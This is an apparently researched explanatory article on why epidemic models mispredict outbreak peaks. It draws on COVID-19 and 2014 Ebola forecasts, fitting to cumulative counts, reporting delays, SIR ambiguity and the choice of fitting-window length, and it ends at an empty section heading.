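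A changed forecast does not necessarily mean that the earlier one was a mistake, since it may have been a sound projection of conditions that later changed. But it is hard to infer the cause from the change alone. In the simulated outbreaks, predicted peaks moved a long way even though transmission never changed. Changes in testing can also shift a predicted end date, and Luo concedes that testing might have contributed to Singapore's high volatility, since its cases were concentrated in dormitories for foreign workers.

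The timing of the Singapore example is also doubtful. People infected before 21 April would still have been developing symptoms, getting tested and being added to the case counts over the following week, so the new measures had little time to affect the data up to 28 April. The dormitory outbreak went on until September.

Stable predictions can also be wrong. A model that treats a slowdown as the end of the epidemic can make the same error every day, so its predictions barely move. Luo takes low volatility as a sign that conditions are not changing, and notes that the American predictions were quite stable in early May. A sudden shift in the predicted date may be a good reason to look for a change in behaviour or testing, but the forecaster needs other data to tell which one changed.

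### Ebola in 2014 and the effect of a forecast on behaviour

Assuming constant transmission produces a different error when an outbreak has not yet begun to slow. In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, a report by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues with projections for Liberia and Sierra Leone. According to CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014), the report projected that without additional interventions or changes in community behaviour, the two countries would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correction for underreporting.

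The projection used data from August and, as Infection Control Today explained, did not include the effect of the American relief effort then under way. The higher figure was based on the assumption that there were 2.5 real cases for every reported one. CDC expected about 8,000 reported cases by the end of September, so to reach 550,000, the total would have to double roughly every 18 days for the next sixteen weeks.

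The epidemic ended in 2016 with about 28,600 reported cases, of which about 25,000 were in Liberia and Sierra Leone, the two countries the projection covered. The projection of 550,000 cases by 20 January was about 22 times the two countries' total for the whole epidemic.

The projection of 1.4 million cases would have been badly wrong as a forecast, but it described what could happen if nothing was done. According to KSL, officials had asked Meltzer for that worst case and also for how far additional aid could slow the epidemic. The same model included a scenario in which health workers isolated patients and communities adopted safe burials. For that scenario, emptywheel's *Ebola Outbreak Finally Receding in Sierra Leone; CDC Modeling Was Incredibly Accurate* reports a projection of 25,000 to 30,000 cases by 20 January. That range seems to include unreported cases, so it was probably too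 low, but it was far closer than 1.4 million. Most of the difference between the two projections came from their assumptions about what people would do.

In *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, Chretien and colleagues reviewed 66 published modelling studies and found that most forecasts, like CDC's, predicted many more cases than occurred.

*Ebola Cases and Health System Demand in Liberia* (Drake, Kaul and colleagues, 2015) used a model that allowed for changing behaviour. Rates of hospitalisation, infection among health workers and safe burial could all vary over time, which an early preprint of the study contrasts with CDC's model. With information up to mid-October 2014, it was unclear whether Liberia could contain the epidemic even if 99% of patients went to hospital. Adding information from October and November greatly narrowed the range of possible outcomes, but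 the forecast still depended heavily on behaviour. If hospitalisation fell back to its usual rate of about 70%, transmission would stay only just below the level at which the epidemic could grow again.

A forecast can also change behaviour. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* (Record and Pershing, 2020) points out that Britain and the United States took significant national action against COVID-19 only after Imperial College London had projected millions of deaths without social distancing. Once they acted, the epidemic departed from the projection. This sequence does not prove that the projection caused the action, because signs of an epidemic were also widespread by then.

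Record and Pershing explored this feedback in an SIR model in which the contact rate moves towards a target at a set speed. The target falls either as current infections rise or as the predicted peak rises, which the model continually recalculates from the current state of the outbreak. With their chosen parameters and a fast enough response, reacting to current infections lowered the peak by about 8%, and reacting to the forecast lowered it by about 12%. A slower response, taking about ten time units, still achieved most of the possible reduction when people reacted to the forecast, but had almost no effect when they reacted to current infections.

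The sizes of these effects depend on parameters that Record and Pershing chose for illustration, and the benefit of forecasting follows partly from their assumption that people always cut their contacts when the predicted peak is higher. Their more useful result is that people's response to a wrong forecast widened the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Record and Pershing multiplied the forecast by factors from 0.4 to 1.6 before people responded to it. When the forecast was too high, people reacted more strongly and the real peak was lower, and a forecast that was too low had the opposite effect.

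## Why can a model fit the past closely and still predict the wrong peak?

A model can match past counts closely and still miss the peak, even if nobody changes their behaviour. Before the peak, the curves of very different epidemics can fit the data almost equally well, so a close fit is weak evidence about what happens after the cut-off date. Some common fitting choices also make the forecast look far more certain than it is.

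### São Paulo and Ceará, 2020

*Long-term forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic* (Martinez, Aragon and Nunes, 2020) fitted Richards curves to cumulative COVID-19 cases in two Brazilian states, from each state's first reported case (25 February in São Paulo, 16 March in Ceará) to 8 July. Both curves fitted the data closely. The São Paulo curve implied a final total of 2,276,152 cases and a peak on 28 August. The Ceará curve implied a final total of 221,367 cases and a peak on 16 June.

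Martinez and colleagues call these estimates "highly unrealistic" despite the good fit. São Paulo's peak date is more speculative than Ceará's because it was seven weeks after the cut-off date. Ceará's fell three weeks before the cut-off, so it mostly reflects a slowdown already in the data.

They then refitted the curves to data ending on 28 May, 10 June and 29 June, and finally to a series of cut-off dates from 14 April to 8 July. In both states the predicted total and peak date varied widely with the cut-off date. The paper shows these estimates only in graphs, with Ceará's totals on a logarithmic scale because they were so skewed.

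Around 28 May, reported cases dipped briefly in both states, more so in Ceará, and then rose suddenly. Martinez and colleagues think that delays in diagnosis or notification probably caused the dip. Because the dip resembled the start of a levelling-off, fits to data ending then predicted a peak in the near future. By 10 June, Ceará's reported cases had jumped, and its forecast became much more pessimistic. Reported cases then rose more slowly, perhaps because of social isolation or reduced testing, and the 29 June forecast was less pessimistic than the 10 June one.

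The logistic formula for the final total, K = C/(1 − g/r), shows how a reporting dip can look like an approaching peak. Suppose cases are still growing exponentially, so that the true growth rate g equals r, but a fraction x of today's cases has not yet reached the health ministry. The measured growth rate is then about (1 − x)r, and the formula gives

$$K\approx\frac{C}{x}$$

If 10% of today's cases are missing, the predicted final total is ten times the cases so far, and with r = 0.20 per day the peak appears to be 11 days away. If half are missing, the peak appears to be today. When the late reports arrive, they push the measured growth rate above r, and the formula gives no finite final total. Fitting several weeks of data reduces the effect of one day's error, but reporting delays often affect several of the latest days at once.

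Changes in testing can have the same effect. On 26 February 2020, Italy announced that it would stop testing the contacts of confirmed cases unless they had symptoms. Such a change slows the growth of confirmed cases for a while even if the virus is spreading as fast as before.

### Do SIR-type models have the same problem?

The Richards curve has no compartments, but the Brazilian result also applies to an SIR model with constant rates. Both models allow only one wave, and in both, a slowdown implies that the epidemic is nearing its limit. If the forecaster estimates the susceptible pool from the data, a dip in reported cases lowers the estimate. A one-week dip of less than 2% helped to shrink Nishiura's estimate for Japan by a factor of 289.

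If the forecaster instead fixes the susceptible pool at the whole population, a dip in reported cases delays the predicted peak, as a lockdown does. The same reporting error can therefore make the predicted peak earlier in one model and later in another.

*Modeling the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a teaching notebook, fits Denmark's cumulative cases with both a logistic curve with a free final total and an SIR model with the pool fixed at 5.8 million people. Both models fit the past data reasonably well, but a few more days of data could change their predictions drastically. The two forecasts were nearly identical for some cut-off dates and differed by a factor of 20 or more for others.

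When someone later reran the notebook with data up to March 2022, the SIR fit gave a removal rate so close to zero that the average infectious period would be more than six trillion years. If nobody stops being infectious, the SIR equations reduce to a logistic growth curve whose final total is the entire population. The fitted model was in effect this simpler curve, and the least-squares score included no penalty for such a low removal rate.

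*The challenges of modeling and forecasting the spread of COVID-19* (2020) describes another difficulty with early SIR forecasts. The SIR curve begins with a long, shallow tail, which forecasters have to fit when random variation and missing cases distort the counts most.

### Changing only the last data point

*Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* (Faranda, Pérez Castillo and colleagues, 2020) tested how much a forecast depends on the newest count. It fitted logistic curves to France's cumulative cases from 4 to 20 March 2020. Removing days from the start of the window changed the forecast less than removing days from the end.

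All of these fits had an R² above 0.99. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a curve reproduces, so a perfect fit scores 1. Cumulative cases in a growing outbreak rise so steeply and smoothly that many rising curves score close to 1. The confidence intervals didn't help distinguish good forecasts from bad ones either, because each was about as narrow as the line on the graph.

Faranda and colleagues then replaced the last cumulative count with a random number and refitted the curve, 100 times each for Britain, France and Italy. The random numbers had a mean equal to the true count and a standard deviation of 20% of it. In Britain, where the epidemic was at an early stage, the forecasts varied so widely that they showed little except that cases were growing exponentially. They varied less in Italy, where the epidemic was further along. A 20% error in the last point could change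 the predicted final total by several orders of magnitude, while the same error in the first or middle point had very little effect.

The last point matters most partly because it is the largest, so least squares gives its errors the most weight. There are also no later points to check it against. A count that is too low in the middle of the window looks like an outlier because the later counts are higher, but at the end of the window it looks like a slowdown.

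The test's errors were larger than most real reporting errors, with random numbers ranging from about 65% to 135% of the true count. If cumulative cases are growing at 0.20 per day, yesterday's total is 82% of today's, so about a quarter of the draws would make the cumulative total fall overnight. An 18% error is still possible, because a country that failed to report any cases for a day would have a last point that much too low.

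In a separate experiment, Faranda and colleagues tested how random changes in an SEIR model's rates affect the epidemic. They kept the starting conditions fixed at 50,000 susceptible people and two infectious ones, and let the rates vary by about 20% from day to day. Varying the rate at which exposed people become infectious mostly shifted the epidemic's timing, while varying the transmission or removal rate changed the final total by around 20%.

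The SEIR experiment never refitted the model to altered data, so it does not show that SEIR forecasts, too, depend crucially on the last data point, although Martinez and colleagues cite this work as showing that. It also assumed that the size of the susceptible pool was known, and that size is the main thing an early forecast gets wrong. A 20% spread is tiny compared with the spread of the logistic forecasts, and new random values each day partly cancel out, whereas a lasting error in a rate would not. The Japanese and Danish fits are better evidence that compartmental forecasts are sensitive to recent counts.

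### Why cumulative counts make forecasts look too certain

The intervals around the French forecasts are narrow because the model was fitted to running totals by ordinary least squares, which assumes that the error in each observation is independent of the others. This can be roughly true of daily or weekly counts, but it cannot be true of their running total. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues had warned against the method five years earlier in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (2015), using Ebola as their example.

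Suppose a clinic reports ten cases too many on day 5. The daily count is wrong once, but the cumulative count is ten too high on day 5 and on every later day. If the daily errors are independent and equally variable, the correlation between the cumulative errors on day m and a later day n is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}$$

The errors on days 29 and 30 therefore have a correlation of 0.98. A fitting program that assumes the errors are independent treats them as two separate pieces of evidence, even though the second adds little beyond one new daily count.

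Adding up the daily counts also hides their noise. In an outbreak growing at 0.20 per day, the latest day supplies about 18% of the cumulative total, so a 20% error in that day's count changes the total by less than 4%. The cumulative data look smooth and the curve passes close to them, so the fitting program estimates a very small measurement error.

King and colleagues measured this effect using simulated outbreaks in which infections occurred partly by chance. They generated 500 data sets of 39 weeks for each of three levels of measurement noise. They then fitted a deterministic model, in which the same parameters always produce the same epidemic, to both the weekly and the cumulative counts.

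The estimates of R0 were about right on average with both weekly and cumulative counts, because both curves initially grow at the same exponential rate. But with cumulative counts, the 99% confidence intervals contained the true R0 only about 25% of the time. The fits to cumulative counts also greatly underestimated the measurement noise, while the fits to weekly counts estimated it accurately.

A deterministic model also makes forecasts look too certain, whichever counts it uses. It treats every difference between the curve and the data as a counting error, but some differences come from chance events that change the epidemic itself. If one patient happens to infect ten people, those ten infect others, and the later epidemic is larger. A stochastic model includes such events, so its forecasts spread out with time. The range around a deterministic forecast widens too slowly because the model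 leaves them out.

King and colleagues compared the two approaches on Ebola reports up to 1 October 2014. For Sierra Leone, the stochastic SEIR model fitted to weekly counts gave a much wider forecast range than the deterministic model fitted to cumulative counts. The two fits differed in both model and data, so the comparison does not show how much of the extra width came from each.

The stochastic model also made it easier to see that the fit was poor. King and colleagues simulated 500 epidemics from each fitted model and compared them with the real one. In Guinea, Liberia and the region as a whole, real case counts varied much less from week to week than the simulated ones, although the overall trends looked similar. The Sierra Leone model passed this check but did less well on stricter ones. One likely reason for the poor fit is that Ebola was spreading through local hotspots that shifted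 over time, while the model assumed that everyone mixed evenly.

King and colleagues recommend fitting models to the original counts, never to cumulative ones, and checking carefully what happens whenever an assumption such as independent errors fails. They also advise against forecasting with deterministic models and prefer stochastic ones in most circumstances. To test whether a fitted model resembles the data, they recommend running simulations from it. These steps give a range that better reflects the uncertainty, but they cannot supply information that the early counts lack. King and colleagues set aside which parameters the data can identify, and they do not claim that their SEIR model could forecast Ebola accurately.

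Other fitting choices can produce a narrow interval in the wrong place. Park and Bolker, in *A Note on Observation Processes in Epidemic Models*, compared SIR models that assume people report their infection either when they catch it or when they recover. Choosing the wrong assumption can bias R0 and make its confidence interval too narrow.

*Deterministic epidemic models overestimate the basic reproduction number of observed outbreaks* (2023) describes a bias that comes from which outbreaks get studied. Many introductions of a disease die out by chance, and researchers fit models to the ones that take off. Those outbreaks tend to have started fast by chance, so a deterministic model, which leaves out chance, overestimates the transmission rate when fitted to them.

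According to the Danish notebook, IHME's 95% intervals for the next day's COVID-19 deaths contained the actual number only about 30% of the time between March and August 2020. IHME had fitted an S-shaped curve to cumulative counts, but that may not be the only cause of the low coverage, because there is no analysis in the notebook of how IHME calculated the intervals.

### A matching SIR curve for every R0

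Even data from a complete outbreak may not be enough to determine R0. Shayak, Jahedi and Yorke proved in *Ambiguity in the use of SIR models to fit epidemic incidence data* (2024) that for any outbreak and any R0 above 1, there is an SIR curve with that R0 that matches the outbreak's total number of cases, mean time of infection and standard deviation of infection times.

The proof works by stretching and shifting a curve. Choose any R0 above 1 and solve the SIR model with an infectious period of one day. Multiplying the infectious period by ρ slows the whole epidemic by that factor without changing R0, so the standard deviation is also multiplied by ρ. If the outbreak's standard deviation is σ and the one-day curve's is σ1, the right choice is

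$$\rho=\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_1}$$

Shifting the curve in time then matches the mean time, and scaling its height matches the total. The scaling factor can be adjusted because nobody knows exactly how many people were susceptible or what fraction of infections the data include. Adding detail to the model makes the problem worse. With 30 population groups that differ, for instance, in age and social contacts, the matching parameter sets form a 900-dimensional space.

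Shayak and colleagues caution that a "good fit" in this sense may not be close, because two curves can have the same total, mean and standard deviation but different shapes. To measure how close the curves can get, they generated a noise-free outbreak with an R0 of 2 and an infectious period of 7 days, then fitted SIR models with the wrong infectious period to it. The growth rates in the table are calculated from their estimates, and the last column shows what would happen if everyone halved their contacts while nearly the whole pool was still susceptible.

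| Infectious period | R0 | Error of fit | Share of pool infected | Early growth rate per day | Growth rate with contacts halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1.27 | 3.1% | 39% | 0.135 | −0.18 |
| 7 days (true) | 2.00 | 0 | 80% | 0.143 | 0 |
| 10 days | 2.43 | 0.7% | 88% | 0.143 | 0.02 |
| 20 days | 3.78 | 1.2% | 98% | 0.139 | 0.04 |

Noise in real data would hide errors of 1% to 3%. For New York's Omicron wave, every infectious period from 2 to 30 days gave an error between 5.9% and 6.5%. For London's, one of the two best fits had an infectious period of 1.9 days and an R0 of 1.28, and the other had an infectious period of 29.1 days and an R0 of 5.34. The London fits left out 27 December to 9 January, when the data dipped, probably because of holiday reporting. A forecaster working during that fortnight could not have been sure that the dip was false.

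Ebola researchers faced the same ambiguity. Chretien and colleagues noted that studies using the same data at about the same time reported different R0 values, possibly because models with different R0 values can perform equally well. In *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak*, a change in the infectious period could likewise offset a difference in R0.

The theorem uses only three summary numbers, not the whole curve, so it does not contradict the later proof by Shayak and colleagues that the exact growth and decay rates determine R0.

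The theorem also does not show that peaks are unpredictable. It starts from the total, mean time and spread of a finished outbreak, none of which a forecaster knows before the peak. The matching curves have different values of R0 but describe much the same wave of reported cases, so choosing the wrong R0 among them does little harm to a forecast of those cases if conditions stay the same. Measuring the infectious period separately would help to determine R0, but not the size of the wave of reported cases.

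The choice of R0 matters much more when forecasting the effect of a policy. The four models in the table describe almost the same epidemic as long as people keep mixing normally. If people halve their contacts early on, infections fall by about 17% a day in the first model, stay level in the second and keep growing in the other two.

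## Is it better to fit all the data or only the most recent?

When people change their behaviour partway through an outbreak, the counts from before the change reflect a transmission rate that no longer applies. A forecaster can drop those counts, but estimates from a shorter fitting window have larger random errors, and the data determine fewer of the parameters.

Suppose daily cases grow at 0.20 per day for 14 days, then at 0.10 per day because people have reduced their contacts. By day 28 the forecaster has 29 daily counts, each with a random error of about 20%, and fits a straight line to their logarithms. The table shows the middle 95% of results from repeated fits with new random errors. The last column is the forecast for day 42 divided by the true value, assuming growth stays at 0.10.

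| Data used | Estimated growth rate per day | Forecast for day 42 ÷ true value |
|---|---|---|
| Days 0 to 28 | 0.14 to 0.16 | 2.2 to 3.6 |
| Days 14 to 28 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.6 to 1.7 |
| Days 22 to 28 | 0.03 to 0.17 | 0.3 to 3.6 |

The full-window fit forecasts with a growth rate of about 0.15, halfway between the old rate and the new one. Its range is the narrowest in the table but does not contain the true rate. The seven-day fit is right on average, but any single fit could be badly wrong. Halving the window makes the random error in the growth rate almost three times as large, because the fit uses fewer counts over a shorter time.

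In an SIR model with a seven-day infectious period and half the population susceptible, lowering the growth rate from 0.15 to 0.10 per day reduces the peak prevalence from 8.1% to 5.0%.

Short windows are also more sensitive to regular reporting patterns. If a country reports 30% fewer cases at weekends, a seven-day window that ends on a Sunday underestimates growth by 0.064 per day, compared with 0.004 for a 28-day window that ends on the same day.

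The recent data may be enough to forecast the next two weeks well but not to estimate the peak, because the steady growth from day 14 to day 28 fits a small epidemic as well as a large one. Older data also help estimate how many people have already been infected. If 40% of the population is immune at the start of the window, a model that assumes everyone is susceptible can match the growth rate exactly and still overestimate peak infections by two-thirds.

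### Keeping some data from before the change

Even a forecaster who knows when transmission changed should not always discard everything before that date. The economists Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in 2007 that, after a sudden break in a regression model, including some older data can make forecasts more accurate. The older data bias the estimate towards the old conditions, but they also reduce its random error. For a growth rate fitted to n daily counts on a logarithmic scale, the expected squared error is

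$$(w\delta)^2+\frac{12\,\sigma^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here δ is the size of the drop in the growth rate, σ is the random error in each logarithm, and w is the weight that the fit gives to the old growth rate. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated growth rate per day, calculated from this formula for one week after the change. By then the forecaster has eight counts from the new conditions, again with 20% noise.

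| Data used | Growth fell from 0.20 to 0.10 | Growth fell from 0.20 to 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| No older days | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 2 older days | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| 5 older days | 0.041 | 0.019 |
| 14 older days | 0.073 | 0.023 |
| 14 older days, with a separate growth rate | 0.024 | 0.024 |

Including two older days helps even when the growth rate has halved, because the fit gives the old rate a weight of only 15% while the random error falls by more than a quarter. When growth has dropped only slightly, including all 14 older days is better than including none. Older data therefore help most when the change is small or recent and the counts are noisy.

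The model in the last row estimates one growth rate before the change and another after it, with the two lines meeting on the known date. The older counts no longer bias the new rate, but they still help estimate the level at which the new growth began.

Forecasters rarely know the date or size of the change. In England's Omicron wave, admissions peaked about 16 days after growth slowed, too soon for modellers to measure the change. Pesaran and Timmermann also considered averaging the forecasts from several windows when the date of a change is unknown.

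### Rolling windows, change points and gradual drift

Refitting on a rolling window is the simplest way to follow changing transmission. The forecast assumes that conditions in the latest window will last. After a sudden change, a window of w days contains some data from before the change until w days have passed.

A change-point model keeps all the data but lets the transmission rate change on certain dates. *Inferring change points in the COVID-19 spreading reveals the effectiveness of interventions* (Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues, 2020) fits an SIR model of this kind to Germany's first COVID-19 wave. Such a forecast assumes that the latest rate will continue, unless the forecaster adds a future change as a scenario. It also needs enough data from after the last change. In Spain, the start of confinement was known, but forecasters could not tell from the first 18 days of data after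 it whether the epidemic would peak.

A fitted change point shows when growth changed, but not why. Dehning and colleagues concluded that the German interventions had worked, while *Change points in the spread of COVID-19* (2020) questioned their effectiveness. The cause matters for the forecast because a slowdown due to school closures may end when schools reopen, whereas one due to voluntary caution may last as long as people feel at risk.

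Transmission can also drift gradually. Davarci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic parameterization of a modified SEIRD model*, combined a rolling window with drift. SEIRD is the SEIR model with an added group for deaths. They used data from California, Texas, Florida, New York and Illinois between March and August 2020, and proceeded in four steps:

1. Fit the model to seven days of cumulative cases and deaths, then move the window forward by one day and repeat.
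2. For each day, average the estimates from all the windows that contain it, usually seven.
3. Draw a smooth curve through the daily averages of each parameter.
4. Extend the curves past the cut-off date and run the model for four more weeks.

Each seven-day window has only 14 numbers from which to estimate five rates. Davarci and colleagues therefore restricted every rate to a range based on earlier studies and penalised sharp jumps between windows. They also used antibody surveys to choose among the fits. These restrictions and surveys supplied much of the information that the windows lacked.

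Extending a trend is risky because gradual drift and a sudden change can look alike. Suppose a forecaster fits the 29 counts from the first example with a growth rate that falls by the same amount each day. The best fit starts at 0.24 per day and ends at 0.06. If the decline continues, cases peak on day 37, nine days after the cut-off. A change-point model fitted to the same counts gives a growth rate of 0.10 per day and no peak. Within the window, the two curves typically differ by only about 5%, much less than the 20% noise in each count.

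A more cautious model lets transmission move up or down at random from its latest value, so the central forecast is based on transmission close to its current level, and the range widens the further ahead the forecast goes. If the growth rate typically changes by 0.01 from one day to the next, the 95% range for daily cases two weeks ahead extends a factor of 1.9 above and below the central forecast. Four weeks ahead, the factor is 5.6, even if the forecaster knows today's growth rate exactly.

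### Passing estimates from one window to the next

A forecaster can fit a model to short windows of data and carry information from each window into the next. In *Sequential time-window learning with approximate Bayesian computation*, Valeriano, Cintra and colleagues (2022) fitted an SEIRD model to Brazil's cumulative COVID-19 cases and deaths in windows of 10 to 50 days, each ending five days after the one before it. They used the posterior from each window as the prior for the next, and compared this with fits that used a flat prior for every window.

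Their program also adjusted the length of the window. It made the next window five days longer if the latest fit was at least as good as the previous one, and five days shorter if the fit was worse, since a poor fit may mean that transmission has changed within the window. In their tests, this gave much the same results as a fixed length, but the forecaster didn't have to choose one.

Passing on the posterior reduced the error of the 10-day forecasts about tenfold and the error inside the fitting windows about a hundredfold. Valeriano and colleagues repeated the test for six other countries, and in all seven countries the method fitted better in more than 96% of cases. It made little difference in the first few windows, when the model had accumulated little information. The earliest forecasts also tended to overestimate growth.

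The forecasts probably improved partly because the search for parameters worked better, and not only because it used information from earlier windows. A flat prior does not prevent a close fit, so a hundredfold difference in fit suggests that the searches from flat priors often failed to find the best parameters.

The windows also overlap, so with 30-day windows that move by five days, each day's data enter about six fits. Under Bayes' rule, a posterior can become the next prior only if the new data have not already been used. This method therefore counts the same evidence repeatedly and can make the parameters look too certain. It also assumes that parameters change little between windows, which would be false after a sudden lockdown.

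### Which window length gave the best forecasts?

Most studies that compare window lengths score forecasts one to four weeks ahead, not the predicted peak. Their results also depend on how many unknowns the model has.

Short windows did moderately better in a study of the West African Ebola epidemic, *Using digital surveillance tools for near real-time mapping* (Bhatia, Lassmann and colleagues, 2021). The researchers estimated the current reproduction number from recent cases and held it constant for the next four weeks. Their model did not have to estimate the number of susceptible people, so two weeks of data could be enough to fit it.

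Even so, with a two-week window only 48.7% of the later weekly counts fell inside the 95% forecast intervals. The share was 58% one week ahead and 45% four weeks ahead, and it was lowest during epidemic growth, at 30.8%. The forecasts tended to be too high during growth and too low during decline, as happens when a forecaster assumes the current rate will continue and transmission then changes.

For SIR models, the evidence is more mixed. Karami and colleagues (2026) studied three American COVID-19 waves, fitting the model to rolling windows of 10 days and to expanding windows of 30 to 80 days. The table shows how well each approach forecast daily cases over the next 10 days, averaged over six windows of each kind. The weighted interval score penalises a forecast range for being wide and for missing the observed count, so lower scores are better.

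| Wave | Window | Root-mean-square error | Weighted interval score | Counts inside 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–September 2020 | 10 days | 17,200 | 9,700 | 97% |
| June–September 2020 | 30–80 days | 10,000 | 5,500 | 75% |
| November 2020–February 2021 | 10 days | 50,600 | 26,900 | 98% |
| November 2020–February 2021 | 30–80 days | 46,100 | 29,300 | 62% |
| July–October 2021 | 10 days | 75,400 | 47,500 | 62% |
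| July–October 2021 | 30–80 days | 62,700 | 42,000 | 37% |

The longer windows gave smaller errors in all three waves, but their intervals contained fewer of the later counts. In the first wave, the average width of the interval fell from about 71,000 cases to 25,000. Karami and colleagues built the intervals by adding noise to the counts and refitting. A longer window averages out more of that noise, which narrows the intervals, but they do not account for a change in transmission. In the second wave, the narrower intervals missed the later counts so often that the overall score was worse, even though the central forecasts were slightly better.

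With 10 days of data, the SIR model scored worse in every wave than a forecast that cases would stay at their latest level. With the longer windows, it beat that forecast in two of the three waves. The short and long windows may have ended on different dates, so the phase of the wave could explain part of the difference. Each fit also started with everyone susceptible except the initial cases, which is a poor assumption for the later waves.

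The Richards curve's forecasts improved more consistently with longer windows. Its interval score fell by 64%, 23% and 35% in the three waves, although at most a third of the later counts were inside its 95% intervals. Ten counts are very few for fitting a curve with so many free parameters.

The length of the fitting window can affect a forecast even when transmission rates are constant. Karami, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting*, simulated an SEIR outbreak with constant rates and an R0 of 2, then fitted the same model by least squares and by Bayesian methods. All the methods forecast the next 30 days poorly when fitted to 50 days of data, but predicted the peak correctly when fitted to 60 days, which ended just before the peak.

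Ten more days of data made the least-squares forecasts worse. Their 95% intervals contained none of the later counts at one forecast horizon and 30% at the other, while the Bayesian intervals contained all of them. With 90 days of data, least squares estimated the transmission rate at 10.09 per day, when the true value was 0.5. The paper suggests the fitting program probably failed to converge on the best parameters. The older data could not have been misleading, because transmission never changed and the model was correct.

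The same methods gave unstable estimates for the 1918 influenza epidemic in San Francisco, where cases peaked on day 32. Least squares estimated a transmission rate of about 1.3 per day from the first 10 or 15 days of data, 0.71 from 20 days, 1.77 from 25 days and about 1.3 again from 30 days. With 30 days of data, just before the peak, least squares predicted a peak that was too late and much too high. It also estimated that every infection had been reported, while the Bayesian fits to the same 30 days estimated that 3% had been.

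For Switzerland's first COVID-19 wave, least squares gave an excellent 10-day forecast from 30 days of data, the first 22 of which had no cases. All the methods failed with 50 days of data, which ended four days before the peak. That result deserves less weight because the model used a population of 47.3 million, more than five times Switzerland's.

Tests on other outbreaks have often compared only a narrow range of window lengths. *Evaluating the forecasting performance of ensemble sub-epidemic frameworks* used 12 statistical and growth-curve models to forecast the 2022–23 mpox epidemic one to four weeks ahead. An earlier version of the paper, *Retrospective evaluation of short-term forecast performance of ensemble sub-epidemic frameworks*, reports that 11 weeks of data gave better forecasts overall than 9 or 10. That was the longest window tested, so a longer one might have done better.

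Forecasters who use wastewater data have another reason to drop old observations, because the measurements change over time. The American surveillance network grew from 209 sampling sites in September 2020 to over 1,500 by the end of 2022. In *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data*, Alhassan, Karami and colleagues (2025) made 133 weekly forecasts with 11 models, all fitted to the latest 10 weeks of data. They chose that length to capture recent conditions while limiting the influence of older ones. They reported errors by model but not by window length, so their results do not show whether 10 weeks was the best choice. *EpiFlow* (2026) also refits its wastewater models on a rolling window.

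Modelers who use a neural network must also choose how much recent history to give it before each forecast, which is separate from how much data to train it on. *EPI-SST* (2026) tested histories of 8, 10, 12 and 14 time steps of COVID-19 hospital admissions. The average errors were 0.41, 0.45, 0.32 and 0.37, so the longest history was not the best. For most lengths, the error varied considerably across the three training runs, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

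Hydrologists have found no single best length either. Van Meerveld, Vis and colleagues (2025), in *What is the optimal length of the calibration period?*, fitted a river-flow model to long records from Japan and Switzerland and found that the best length varied between river catchments, even neighbouring ones. A longer record covers more kinds of flood but may also include years when the land or the measuring equipment was different.

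## What other evidence makes a peak forecast possible earlier?

Early case counts determine little beyond the growth rate, however long the fitting window is. To predict the peak earlier, a forecaster needs other studies to estimate the infectious period, the share of the population that is susceptible, and the fraction of infections that are counted as cases. In an SIR model, these values and the growth rate together determine the size of the peak, as long as people keep mixing as before.

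The table shows how much each measurement would help in Keeling and Dyson's simulated outbreak, which grows at 0.2 per day and peaks at 156 hospital admissions a day per 100,000 people. In each row, one unknown varies and the other two stay at their true values. The ranges are illustrative.

| Unknown (true value) | Range before a study | Peak admissions | Range after a study | Peak admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
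| Infectious period (7 days) | 2–14 days | 113–156 | 5–9 days | 153–156 |
| Initial susceptible fraction (50%) | 20–80% | 62–250 | 45–55% | 141–172 |
| Share of infections admitted (10%) | 3–30% | 47–468 | 8–12% | 125–187 |

The errors in the last two rows multiply. If both quantities are unknown, the peak could be anywhere from 19 to 749 admissions, and studying both narrows the range to 112–206. Measuring the infectious period helps more with peak prevalence, narrowing its range from 2–19% of the population to 8–14%.

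### Infectious period

In a household study, researchers enrol the family of a new case, test everyone repeatedly and record who becomes infected and when. Contact tracers collect similar data outside the home. Researchers can use data from either source to estimate the generation time, which in the SIR model has the same average as the infectious period.

Estimates of the generation time can be too short if researchers collect the data while an outbreak is growing. At that stage, most infectious people caught the disease recently, so tracing new cases back to the people who infected them finds too many short intervals. In the outbreak above, the average interval would be 2.9 days, although the true generation time is 7 days. A forecaster who used the uncorrected 2.9 days would predict a peak prevalence of 3.9% instead of 10.9%, but their forecast of peak admissions would be only 14% too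 low.

A new variant can also make an old estimate wrong, as happened when the Warwick team used Delta's generation time for Omicron.

### Susceptible people

An antibody survey tests blood from a random sample of people to find out how many have already been infected or vaccinated. The proportion without antibodies gives an estimate of S0. Fixing S0 can help a lot, as Nishiura found when refitting the Japanese data.

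Surveys can mislead when few people take part. After Italy's first COVID-19 wave, a national survey with a low response rate estimated that 2.5% of the population had been infected. *SUIHTER* instead used an estimate of about 4.8%, calculated from the number of deaths, and notes that a Spanish survey with a much higher response rate had found 4.6% or 5%. The choice of estimate hardly changes the susceptible share, S0, which is 97.5% with the survey figure and about 95% with the other. It changes estimated severity much more, because the same 35,418 deaths imply that the virus killed 1.2% of infected Italians if 4.8% of the population had caught it, and 2.3% if 2.5% had.

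Antibodies do not always prevent infection. Most adults in England had them before Omicron arrived, so a forecaster who counted only people without antibodies as susceptible would have set S0 far too low.

### Unreported infections and severity

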